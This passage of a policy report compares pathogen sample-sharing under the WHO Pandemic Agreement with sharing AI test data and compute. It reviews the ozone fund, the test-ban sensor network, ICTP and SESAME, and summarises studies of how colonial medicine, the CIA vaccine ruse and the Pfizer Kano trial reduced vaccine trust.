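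South Africa found Omicron early because it had good sequencing laboratories. The governments that imposed the bans didn't yet know how severe the variant was, and even a short delay could give hospitals time to prepare and more people time to get a booster. But that reasoning supports restrictions on everywhere the variant might be, and the bans targeted the region that had searched hardest for it. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the sequencing work, warned that with so few flights arriving, his laboratories could run out of the imported chemicals they needed to study Omicron.

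Hampton and colleagues argue that such bans discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. *Data, disease and diplomacy*, which draws on interviews with leading flu scientists, finds that governments do worry about the economic cost of being named as the source of an outbreak. The incentive is clear, but its effect is harder to show because governments don't disclose that they have hidden a variant. South Africa kept publishing its data. Its scientists had reasons to share other than reward, including their need for help from colleagues abroad and the safety of their own patients. The United States lifted its restrictions at the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

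### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

These experiences led governments to negotiate a broader treaty. The World Health Assembly adopted the legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO and donate at least half of that. The agreement cannot take effect until governments finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which has to settle who gives what to whom and when.

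Member states had planned to finish the PABS annex by May 2026, but on 22 May the World Health Assembly gave them another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a text. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) now gives May 2027 as the target.

Two proposals are under discussion. The Africa Group would keep samples and raw data in the countries or regions that produced them. A manufacturer wanting access would first have to accept the data holder's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases and allow different kinds of access for different users. Both proposals include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, binding contracts and a permanent identifier for each sample, so that people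 can trace a sequence to the country it came from.

The main dispute is over when the obligations should begin. In December 2025 more than 80 countries, mostly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted complete draft contracts that would apply from the moment of access. The Group for Equity has 33 members, including India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and China. The EU and other industrialised countries reply that a scientist who looks at a sequence may never make a product from it. They fear that full contracts at that stage would slow research, burden small companies and push people to get the same data elsewhere.

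Support for binding contracts has held up through the year. In September, nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the eighth round raised them (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). In November, Algeria told the talks on behalf of the Africa Group that "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who supply the materials. Indonesia, for the Group for Equity, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity (both statements in Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

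Accounts of the mood in the negotiations differ. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that an EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, warned in September that ideological polarisation could derail the agreement. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites delegates who said that the September round was calm and that nobody saw a reason to rush. Each man had a reason to describe the delay as he did, since Zampetti represents the EU and Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which supports the developing countries' position.

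The poorer countries in these talks are asking for doses from foreign vaccine makers, and most have no realistic alternative to depending on them. They distrust promises that a company or a rich government can drop in an emergency, and they want the return fixed in writing before they share anything. Their experience with COVAX is enough to explain this position, though older memories of colonialism or medical abuse may add to it.

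### The case against tying samples to benefits

Hampton and colleagues want poorer countries to get more vaccines, but they oppose making the supply depend on sharing virus samples. Under a strict exchange, a country without a virus that others want to study would have nothing to offer, even though it needs vaccines too. The link also rewards governments for holding back samples in the hope of a better private deal. The flu framework permits such deals as long as WHO gets the sample as well. Some researchers have already had to develop flu vaccines from second-best strains because they couldn't negotiate access to the right ones. Many benefit-sharing contracts are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair.

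Their alternative is to share samples openly and to spend on vaccine production and skills in poorer regions before a pandemic begins. Something like this has happened in Indonesia, where Swiss and Indonesian researchers collaborated to transfer technology for formulating pandemic flu vaccines. But local production takes years to build, and poorer countries would be giving up their one bargaining chip for a promise of investment, so their hesitation is understandable after 2021.

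Another objection is that virus samples give countries less bargaining power than they seem to. Love (2026), of Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns on access to medicines, points out in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a company refused a virus by one country can often get it from another country or from a database. Proving that a product came from a particular sample may also be impractical. Love would instead impose the obligation when a company asks permission to sell its vaccine, because governments have real power over the company at that point and scientists could share data freely in the meantime.

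This would probably be easier to enforce, but it changes who enforces it. A company needs permission to sell in Europe much more than it needs permission to sell in Malawi, so Malawi would rely on European regulators to insist on its share, possibly when Europeans were short of vaccine themselves. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November, gave another reply, that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it. That distinction matters more to a large company with lawyers and shareholders than to one willing to take the legal risk.

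Benefit-sharing laws also work better for some countries than for others. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* compares Brazil and Namibia, two countries with such laws. Brazil can negotiate from a stronger position because it has its own pharmaceutical industry and public laboratories. Countries with the least capacity most need a common rule, because they do worst when they bargain alone.

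### A sample, a vaccine and a benefit in AI

The closest equivalent in AI to a virus sample is a record of a model failing, such as a set of Hausa questions that a chatbot answers with dangerous medical advice, or a clinic's report of a patient who followed such advice. A collection of text or speech in a local language is another candidate, and it suits benefit-sharing better than a virus does. Fidler's objection that Indonesians had done nothing to create H5N1 applies less well here, because Hausa speakers created their language, and translators and annotators do a great deal of work to turn it into usable data.

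But AI companies already hold many of the samples in their usage logs, whereas a virus stays in Indonesia until someone ships it. A government could keep its tests in the country, as the Africa Group proposes for pathogens, and show developers only the scores. This would also prevent a company from making the results meaningless by training its model on the test questions. Testing a closed model still sends the questions to its owner, so the plan needs either an open-weight model or a binding promise from the owner not to keep them.

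In AI, the counterpart of the vaccine is a repaired model or a better safety filter. A correction to a model's answers in Hausa would not run out as vaccine doses do, so the greater danger is that the developer never makes it. A contract that gave the developer a deadline to fix faults reported by poorer countries could therefore be valuable to them, while one that reserved 10% of the corrections for them would be useless.

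Computing time is scarce, as vaccines are, so contracts could reserve a percentage of it too. A company that used African test data might, for example, set aside a fixed share of its computing capacity for independent researchers in the countries that supplied the data. The flu contracts are a useful model because the amount reserved grows with production and nobody has to renegotiate it each year. However, an export control could override a computing contract, just as it could override the flu contracts.

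The comparison is weakest on bargaining power. Other countries needed Indonesia's samples because an outbreak there could reach London or Chicago within days. If a chatbot gives bad farming advice in Kiswahili, the people at risk are mostly Kiswahili speakers. Withholding the evidence would hurt them first, and a company might not notice.

Some faults do put everyone at risk. People anywhere can exploit the weakness to prompts that mix Hindi and English, using machine translation if necessary. A team in Chennai that found such a fault in a new model would have information its developer urgently needed. The team could ask for computing time or access to the model's internals in return. But until the two sides agreed on terms, attackers could find and use the same fault, including against people in Chennai.

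## Historical cases: shared arrangements that poorer countries accepted

Lower-income countries have also joined shared arrangements and kept using them. Four examples are a fund that helps replace ozone-destroying chemicals, a sensor network that detects nuclear tests, a physics centre in Italy and an X-ray source in Jordan. Judging foreign supply only by Tarapur and COVAX leaves out these cases and repeats the invented institute's mistake of recalling the past selectively.

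### The ozone fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their use. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a loose promise of technical help, and China and India refused to join on those terms. Richer countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs (Pfluger 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*), and China and India wanted them to pay the full extra cost of replacing the chemicals.

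China and India had a strong bargaining position because, like Indonesia with its virus samples, they could put everyone at risk by refusing to cooperate. By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four, and demand was rising quickly. Forecasts suggested that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four kept to the treaty's timetable.

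In June 1990, richer countries agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund to pay "incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching chemicals. A refrigerator factory, for example, can claim for converting its production line but not for its ordinary running costs. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that the fund could reach $240 million in its first three years, with a quarter coming from the United States. China announced that it intended to join, and a day later India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to do the same.

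The fund's first budget was $160 million. A year later, at the meeting where members welcomed China's decision, they raised it to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Britain's parliament. China joined the protocol on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, according to the treaty records in Overheid.nl's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, though Pfluger dates both countries' signatures to June 1990.

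One of India's main worries was depending on a few foreign companies. India could make CFCs but not the chemicals that would replace them. Some of those chemicals were only a stopgap for a few decades, so Indian manufacturers might have to buy substitutes from abroad and later buy replacements for them. Indian officials therefore wanted the technology itself, while the companies wanted to protect their patents. The amended treaty asks governments to take every practicable step to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms. This is much weaker than forcing a company to license a patent, but India joined anyway.

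Pfluger attributes both decisions to the offer of money and technology, combined with the threat of restricted trade for countries that stayed out of the treaty. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* also finds that access to the fund was a major reason for China's ratification. But by Overheid.nl's dates, more than twenty poorer countries, including Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil, had joined before the London meeting, so the fund can't account for every poorer country's membership. Most of these early members used few CFCs and had ten extra years to comply, so joining was a small burden.

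Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that spends the money, and each group chooses its own members. If they cannot reach consensus, the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* require two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. Four recipients can therefore block any decision, even if the three other recipients and all seven donors support it and so have more than two-thirds of the votes. Four donors can also block any decision. In 2025 Lesotho, Togo and Cuba each had the same vote as the United States and Japan.

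*Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equality "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". Governments in the wider treaty also prefer to decide by consensus. In July 2026 they faced a possible vote over seats on a different committee. According to the Ozone Secretariat, a vote would have been the first failure of consensus in the protocol's 40-year history.

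Recipients have less power over how much money the fund gets. All the treaty's members set the budget every three years, but the donors have to be willing to pay it. Before talks in Kigali in November 2026, an expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Governments agreed on $695 million, or 57% of the lower estimate. Only $360 million of this was new money, and $335 million came from unspent funds. The Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate, and the unspent money suggests that the fund had no immediate shortage. But the budget is much smaller than the $965 million for the previous three years, even though recipients have half the committee's votes.

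Donors had pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund by 2025, and it had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, from factory conversions to training for customs officers. Developing countries have phased out CFCs and several other ozone-destroying chemicals. Countries that used only small amounts received about $350 million, under 8% of approved spending, so most of the money went to countries that used more of the chemicals, not to the poorest ones. The fund's climate figures are less reliable, because it puts avoided emissions at 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in one place and 51.1 billion in another, for nearly the same years.

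An outside assessment, MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), found that the fund, with a small staff, had met or was on course to meet the vast majority of its targets. It also criticised delays, onerous reporting, and evaluations that recorded results without explaining them. MOPAN is a network of 19 governments that assess the organisations they fund, so the assessment mainly reflects the donors' view. Only 36 people answered its survey, fewer than half from recipient countries.

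MOPAN also noted large unexplained emissions of CFC-11, which the world had supposedly stopped making. Scientists later used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Much of the Global South has few such stations. At the Kigali meeting, governments discussed building more, including who would pay, who would share the data and who would be liable for problems. Although these governments had shared a fund for 35 years, they couldn't agree on the arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

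DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* calls the ozone case "remarkably particular", and Pfluger doubts that the model would work for other problems. Affordable substitutes for CFCs existed, and few people cared which gas their refrigerator used. Poorer countries seeking a similar fund for AI risk research would also have no threat as strong as building more CFC factories.

### The test-ban sensor network

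The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and 187 countries have signed it. It isn't in force because nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and India, still need to ratify it. A preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of the treaty's monitoring network anyway.

When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in about 90 countries. Some stations record ground vibrations, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The recordings go to Vienna, where software and analysts list the time, place and size of each event. Every signatory may receive the lists and the raw recordings. The CTBTO doesn't declare that an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to governments.

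A government with the recordings can repeat the analysis and reach its own conclusion, while one with only the lists would have to trust the analysts in Vienna. In AI risk research, the equivalent would be to give Kenya's safety institute every question and answer from a test, instead of just the model's score.

National data centres, which are often part of a country's earthquake or nuclear agency, check the recordings. When the international data centre in Vienna lists an event near the border, national staff can download recordings from several stations and add those from their own seismometers. They then recalculate the location and judge whether the signal looks like an earthquake, a mine blast or a nuclear test. Well over a hundred countries have set up a centre, but this number is a poor measure of use because a centre with one trained analyst counts the same as one with twenty.

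The data was of little use to countries without analysts to interpret it. The CTBTO therefore runs courses, supplies computers to some centres and gives away its NDC-in-a-Box software. Staff learn to read seismic recordings, locate events and use weather models to work out where radioactive particles came from. The courses have to continue because trained people move to other jobs. A programme that gave universities AI test data or computing time would probably need to budget for similar training.

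The network is also useful to governments that have little interest in nuclear tests. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the CTBTO began sending data to tsunami warning centres, including some in Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines. Membership is cheap for poor countries because the CTBTO adapts the United Nations' scale of payments. The smallest contributors owe little more than a thousand dollars a year, while the United States owes over a fifth of the budget. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 85 countries that had paid in full by 24 May, including Laos, Nepal, Senegal and Zambia. That is fewer than half of the signatories, but the others had seven months left to pay.

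Host countries operate the stations on their territory and can stop sending data. In August 2019, several Russian stations that check for radioactive particles stopped sending data in the days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site. A Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary. Other stations in the network had already recorded the blast, so Russia could withhold only part of the evidence, but the missing measurements might have helped show what had exploded.

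India has never signed the treaty, although signing would give it the same data as everyone else. It objected that the treaty would stop new tests without requiring the existing nuclear powers to disarm, and access to data did not address that objection. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. As with fuel for Tarapur, it refused the conditions attached to the service.

### Shared science in Trieste and Jordan

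Abdus Salam, a Pakistani physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize, left Lahore for Cambridge in 1954, partly because he was cut off from other researchers in his field. He wanted scientists in poorer countries to keep up with research without having to emigrate. Some delegates to the IAEA from richer countries saw no need for this. Salam recalled one of them comparing theoretical physics to a Rolls-Royce and saying that poorer countries needed only carts. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics opened in Trieste in 1964 with Salam as its director.

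Scientists apply to the centre as individuals, and it has no member countries. Italy pays most of the costs and supervises the centre together with the IAEA and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. One scheme pays for a scientist to make several visits over six years, so a lecturer from Dhaka can spend a few weeks working with specialists in Trieste and then return to the same job at home. Scientists have made well over 100,000 visits, and the centre has partner institutes in Brazil, Mexico, Rwanda and China.

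The number of visits indicates demand, but it does not measure how many visitors stayed in science or in their own countries. The centre depends heavily on one government's budget, and people who cannot get an Italian visa cannot attend in person.

SESAME is a synchrotron near Amman. Its magnets steer electrons around a ring, which makes them give off intense light, including X-rays. Researchers use the light to study things such as proteins, polluted soil and ancient bones. The laboratory opened in 2017, after more than a decade of construction. Its members include Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey, some of which don't recognise one another. Each member has one vote on the governing council.

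Members pay the running costs, but outsiders provided much of the equipment. Germany donated parts of an old Berlin synchrotron, and the European Union helped pay for new magnets. Researchers submit proposals, and panels of scientists rank them on merit. Those who get time on the machine collect their own raw data and take it home. Governments could allocate time on a shared GPU cluster in much the same way.

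SESAME struggled for money from the start. Sanctions made it hard for Iran to transfer its contributions, even though it was willing to pay. The cost of electricity threatened the laboratory's operation until a solar plant funded by the European Union opened in 2019. In 2010 assassins killed two Iranian physicists who had worked with the project, yet Iran remained a member. The laboratory also began with only a few experimental stations, so researchers who needed other equipment still had to travel to Europe or elsewhere.

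### Whether the terms explain acceptance

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who votes | What users receive | Alternatives they keep | Can one state stop supply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Richer members | Developed and developing countries equally | Grants and technology, with no shared raw data | Their own converted factories | No, but a large donor could stop paying |
| Test-ban network | All members, with richer ones paying more | Each member | Raw data and findings | Their own sensors | Only from stations on its territory |
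| Trieste centre | Mostly Italy | Italy, UNESCO and the IAEA | Training and help with research | Jobs at home and other institutes | Italy could, by withdrawing its money |
| SESAME | Members, with outside donors for much of the equipment | Each member | Raw data from their own experiments | Synchrotrons elsewhere | Jordan could close the site |

Equal votes may matter to poorer countries mostly when joining an arrangement means giving something up. Their governments have no vote at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, and Italy pays most of its costs, but their scientists have kept going there for sixty years. The centre is useful and free, and they give up nothing to use it. A scientist who loses a place there still has a job at home. China and India had more at stake in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances because they had to close or convert factories.

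The ozone treaty comes closest to a test of whether terms matter, since China and India refused one version and accepted another. But the London meeting added money, equal votes and a promise of technology all at once, and the evidence of ozone loss had also become more alarming since 1987. The money may have been enough for China, which mainly wanted to keep its economy growing and its exporters competitive. India cared more about control and technology, although Pfluger thinks payments and the threat of trade restrictions persuaded both countries. Neither was offered the money without the votes, so the effect of the votes remains unknown.

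Good terms do not always persuade governments to join or stay. India rejected the test-ban treaty despite equal access to its data, and Bahrain, a founding member of SESAME, left despite having an equal vote. Terms probably do affect how many governments will support an arrangement, as they did for the nuclear fuel bank.

The ability to keep an alternative is the only feature in the table that all four arrangements clearly share. This fits hold-up theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people accept useful things at a low price. With five features and only four cases, many explanations would fit equally well.

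All four arrangements also lasted long enough to be well documented. A shared laboratory that closed after three years, or that no government joined, would have left a much thinner record. If many such failures also gave members equal votes and raw data, those features would be weak explanations for the successes. For governments considering regional chip pools, SESAME is better evidence of the practical problems of sharing an expensive machine, such as late payments and electricity bills, than of whether their neighbours will join.

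## Studies of whether past abuses lower trust today

A few cases cannot show whether a past abuse changes what people do or is only a reason they give for it. *In this Nigerian city, Pfizer phobia looms over the vaccine rollout* (The Day, 2021) reports that parents and teachers in Kano told children about a drug trial that the American company Pfizer ran there in 1996. Najib Ibrahim, a 19-year-old tailor in Kano, said he wouldn't let even an enemy take Western medicines. The trial and the newspaper reports that exposed it both came before his birth. The trial may have caused his distrust, or he may have disliked foreign medicine for other reasons and mentioned the trial because it is well known in Kano.

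Economists try to distinguish between these possibilities with natural experiments, studies that use an event outside the researchers' control to estimate cause and effect. They compare people who live in similar conditions today but whose communities had different experiences in the past. If the groups now behave differently and have no other differences, the past is the likely cause. Three such studies concern medicine, where surveys record who accepted a vaccine or a blood test.

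### French doctors in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French military teams toured villages in Cameroon, Chad, Gabon, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease that tsetse flies carry. They forced villagers, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that included spinal taps. Atoxyl, an arsenic compound they used as a treatment, partly or totally blinded up to 20% of patients. A later drug, Lomidine, sometimes caused gangrene or death. Doctors considered Lomidine too dangerous for Europeans, and it did not prevent the disease.

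Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, used French military archives to count how many years out of 30 the teams had visited each area. They compared these counts with two measures from health surveys from 1994 to 2014: the share of nine standard vaccinations that each of about 50,000 young children had received, and whether each of about 71,000 people had refused a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV.

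Fifteen years of visits were associated with a vaccination share 5.8 percentage points lower (the average was 53%) and a blood test refusal rate 5.4 points higher (the average was 4.8%). These estimates control for differences in climate, disease, wealth, schooling and exposure to the slave trade.

The figures could still be misleading, because the French chose where to go. If they went most often to places that were already suspicious of outsiders, the campaigns would be blamed for suspicion that existed before them. Lowes and Montero therefore looked for a factor that drew the teams to an area but did not otherwise affect vaccination today. They chose how much better the soil suits cassava than millet.

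Tsetse flies live near the places where people soak cassava to remove its cyanide. Cassava also produces more food per acre than millet, so farmers clear less of the bush that shelters the flies. Areas with good cassava soil had more sleeping sickness, and the teams visited them more often. Lowes and Montero used only the variation in visits that the soil predicts. They estimated that fifteen years of visits raised refusals by 8.2 points and lowered the vaccination share by about 12.5 points.

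The result for refusals is fairly solid, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 14 points. The vaccination result is much less certain. Its interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 2, so the soil method alone doesn't establish that vaccination fell.

Soil suited to cassava might also affect health care in ways unrelated to the French medical campaigns. Cameroon can be used to check this, because Britain ruled a strip in the west and ran no such campaigns there. Within 50 kilometres of the old border, soil suited to cassava is associated with lower vaccination and more refusals on the formerly French side, but with neither on the formerly British side. People on both sides now live under the same national government. Any other explanation would have to involve a different French policy that also affected cassava areas most.

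Refusing a blood test is an imperfect measure of distrust, since some people fear the needle or the result. Fear of the needle is unlikely to explain differences between districts, because a finger prick hurts about the same everywhere. Fear of the result is also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern holds for the anaemia test alone, and few people dread an anaemia result as they might an HIV result. People in heavily visited areas were also more likely to have had no contact with a clinic in the past year, even though they lived as close to one as people elsewhere.

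The damage seems to extend to aid projects. Lowes and Montero examined 215 projects in four of the five countries, using the World Bank's six-point project ratings. Health projects were rated lower in areas with more visits. The difference was about one step for an area with an average history of visits, from "moderately satisfactory" to "moderately unsatisfactory". Projects in other sectors did no worse in these areas. This evidence on aid projects is the weakest part of the study, because the sample is small, only some of the projects concerned health, and the researchers did not use the soil method here.

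Families probably pass the distrust on. In Cameroon, the past exposure of a person's own ethnic group to the campaigns predicted refusals about twice as strongly as the exposure of other groups living in the same place, though the difference is not statistically clear. The Eton people of central Cameroon have a song about the painful injections and the policemen who hit anyone too slow to fetch water.

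### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive there, hoping to get DNA from children in the compound. The Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The vaccines were apparently genuine, so the abuse was the deception rather than physical injury.

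The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. After the revelation, it stepped up its campaign against vaccination and told parents that health workers might be spies, a claim that now had some basis in fact.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after the revelation, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They expected the Taliban's message to reach and persuade more parents where that support was high. The calculation, known as difference-in-differences, is simple in outline:

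effect = (change in vaccination where Islamist support was high) − (change where it was low)

The subtraction removes the effects of nationwide changes, such as a vaccine shortage, and of lasting differences between districts, such as poverty. It works only if the two kinds of district would otherwise have followed similar trends, as they had before July 2011.

Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% of the usual rate in districts with high Islamist support compared with districts with low support. A typical difference in Islamist support between districts (one standard deviation) lowered polio vaccination by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann studied 18,795 children and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card.

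Fewer visits from vaccinators probably don't explain the fall, because official records show no relative decline in vaccination drives in the high-support districts. The Taliban's killings of health workers began only in July 2012, when the last children in the sample were being born. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a formal health worker and more likely to use spiritualists, homeopaths and other informal healers.

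The main difficulty is separating the effect of the CIA's deception from that of the Taliban's propaganda about it. Vaccination fell most where people got little of their news from mainstream media, although those media had covered the scheme well. It also fell more for girls, who were rumoured to be the particular targets of sterilisation. Both patterns suggest that the propaganda played a part. The estimate therefore covers the combined effect of a true scandal and an organised effort to exploit it, and the scandal alone might have had a much smaller effect. The method also misses any loss of trust that was equal everywhere in Pakistan.

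The effect weakened for children born after mid-2012. By then vaccinators had started working with religious leaders and carrying religious texts and videos that endorsed vaccines. This may be why trust recovered, or memories of the news may have faded.

### Pfizer's drug trial in Kano

Pfizer tested Trovan, a new antibiotic, on children in Kano during a severe meningitis epidemic. It gave Trovan to 100 children and an established drug to another 100, allegedly at too low a dose. Eleven children died, five on Trovan and six on the other drug. Some parents said nobody had told them their children were part of an experiment.

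The Washington Post published the story in December 2000. A panel appointed by the Nigerian government found Pfizer at fault, but Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said meningitis had killed the children. In 2009 the company settled with Kano state for a reported $75 million.

Archibong and Annan (2023), in *'We Are Not Guinea Pigs'*, studied routine vaccination after news of the trial broke. They compared Muslim with non-Muslim mothers, because the victims were Muslim and Muslim religious leaders led the protests. They also compared children born after 2000 with children born before the trial, about 66,000 children in all. Because they compared mothers within the same state and year, a cut in one state's health budget could not produce the result.

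Vaccination rates for Muslim mothers' children fell relative to those for other mothers' children, by 6.7 percentage points for tuberculosis, 5.9 for the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine, 5.3 for measles and 4 for polio. These falls were between 8% and 17% of the earlier rates for Muslim mothers' children. Archibong and Annan estimate that treating the extra illness could have cost over $81 million, more than the settlement, but they assume that a quarter of unvaccinated children fell ill.

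A gap in the data weakens the comparison. The surveys have no records for children born from 1991 to 1997, so every child in the "before" group was born by 1990. Muslim and non-Muslim mothers could have diverged for some other reason in the following decade. For example, doctors became scarcer in majority-Muslim areas, although the share of nurses and midwives rose.

It is also odd that the fall appears mainly in districts where Muslims are a minority, while the estimates for majority-Muslim districts are close to zero. Archibong and Annan suggest that Muslims living among non-Muslims rely more on religious networks, which carried the warnings. Another possible reason is that nearly everyone in Kano is Muslim, so the comparison includes hardly any non-Muslim mothers and would miss a fall that everyone shared. The estimates for majority-Muslim districts are also imprecise. For the combined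 vaccine, the margin of error runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 8. The results are therefore least informative about Kano, where the abuse took place.

| Study | Who is compared | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowes and Montero | Areas that French teams visited more and less often | Per 15 years of visits, vaccination 5.8 points lower and test refusals 5.4 points higher | The soil method gives an uncertain result for vaccination |
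| Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann | Children born before and after the revelation, in districts with more and less Islamist support | Vaccination 23% to 39% lower where support was high | The CIA's deception and the Taliban's propaganda came together |
| Archibong and Annan | Muslim and non-Muslim mothers, before the trial and after the news | Vaccination 4 to 6.7 points lower | No data on births from 1991 to 1997 |

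All three studies have serious weaknesses, but the weaknesses differ and the results point in the same direction. This suggests that history probably changes behaviour, at least towards medicine, and is not just an excuse people give afterwards.

### How far the distrust spreads

In these cases people turned away from suppliers who had done nothing wrong. After Pfizer tested an antibiotic, some mothers avoided measles and polio vaccines. After the CIA hired one doctor, parents in other cities began to suspect ordinary health workers. Similarly, a scandal at one American AI company might deter patients from using a chatbot built by a Kenyan university.

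In Cameroon and Gabon, Lowes and Montero found that people from heavily visited areas trusted their neighbours, police, courts and parliament as much as anyone else did. The survey had no questions about trust in foreigners, but the World Bank projects weakly suggest that the distrust did not extend to foreign institutions in general, because only the Bank's health projects did worse in those areas.

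A grandparent's memory of forced injections is therefore a good reason to expect resistance to a vaccination campaign, but not to a data centre. AI in health care is a less clear case, because patients in Cameroon might refuse an injection just as often when a nurse uses a chatbot to recommend it. Past abuses involving computers or personal data, and the cut-offs of 2026, are probably more relevant to trust in AI in general than colonial medicine is.

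The findings differ on who reacts most. In Nigeria, vaccination fell most clearly among mothers with some schooling, who were more likely to have read the news. In Pakistan, it fell furthest where few people followed mainstream news. What people heard, and from whom, may matter more than their education. AI researchers tend to hear when a model is withdrawn, so they may react to losing access more strongly than the general public does.

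The effects in Pakistan began to fade within about a year, while those in Central Africa were still measurable more than half a century after the last campaign. The French teams used force on millions of people over decades, which may lower trust for longer than a news story does, but with only three cases, this is a guess.

A stricter test would be to offer people the same service from randomly assigned suppliers. Lowes and Montero cite a 2019 experiment of this kind by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani in Oakland, California. Black men there were more likely to accept a flu vaccine and blood tests when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor rather than a white one. Because the service was the same, the difference came from who offered it. However, the experiment tested the effect of race within one country, not the effect of a supplier's nationality.

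An experiment on AI could give clinics in Nairobi the same chatbot but tell each clinic, at random, that its maker was Kenyan, American or Chinese. If the researchers also varied the price, they could measure how large a discount offsets a clinic's reluctance to use a chatbot from a particular country. The results would be direct evidence on whether history or cost matters more to acceptance, which cannot be determined from vaccination records or opinion polls.

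### Whom people trust to regulate AI

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how far people in 25 countries trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025. It interviewed people in person in all eight of the Global South countries below, so those without an internet connection could take part.

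| Share with some or a lot of trust | Own country | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Median of all 25 countries | 55% | 53% | 37% | 27% |

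Attitudes to foreign regulators differ across these countries. Nigerians trust the United States and China equally, and both far more than their own government. Indians trust their own government most and China least. Brazilians and Argentines have little trust in any government, including their own, so their low trust in the United States may have little to do with Americans in particular. Mexicans trust the United States less than either China or the EU.

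The figures also don't fit a simple prediction that past abuses lower trust today. Most Indians trust the United States on AI, although it stopped supplying Tarapur's fuel and refused India a larger Cray. In Indonesia, a former Dutch colony, 58% trust the EU. Nigeria, where Pfizer ran its trial, has the highest trust in the United States of all the countries surveyed. But these national figures have no comparison group, and trust might have been even higher without the past grievances. Nigeria's average also combines Muslims with people whom the Pfizer affair hardly affected.

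People who like a country tend to trust it on AI. In Turkey, for example, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Many respondents may have been giving their general opinion of a country, since they knew little about AI. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about it, and fewer than half in either country had heard or read at least a little.

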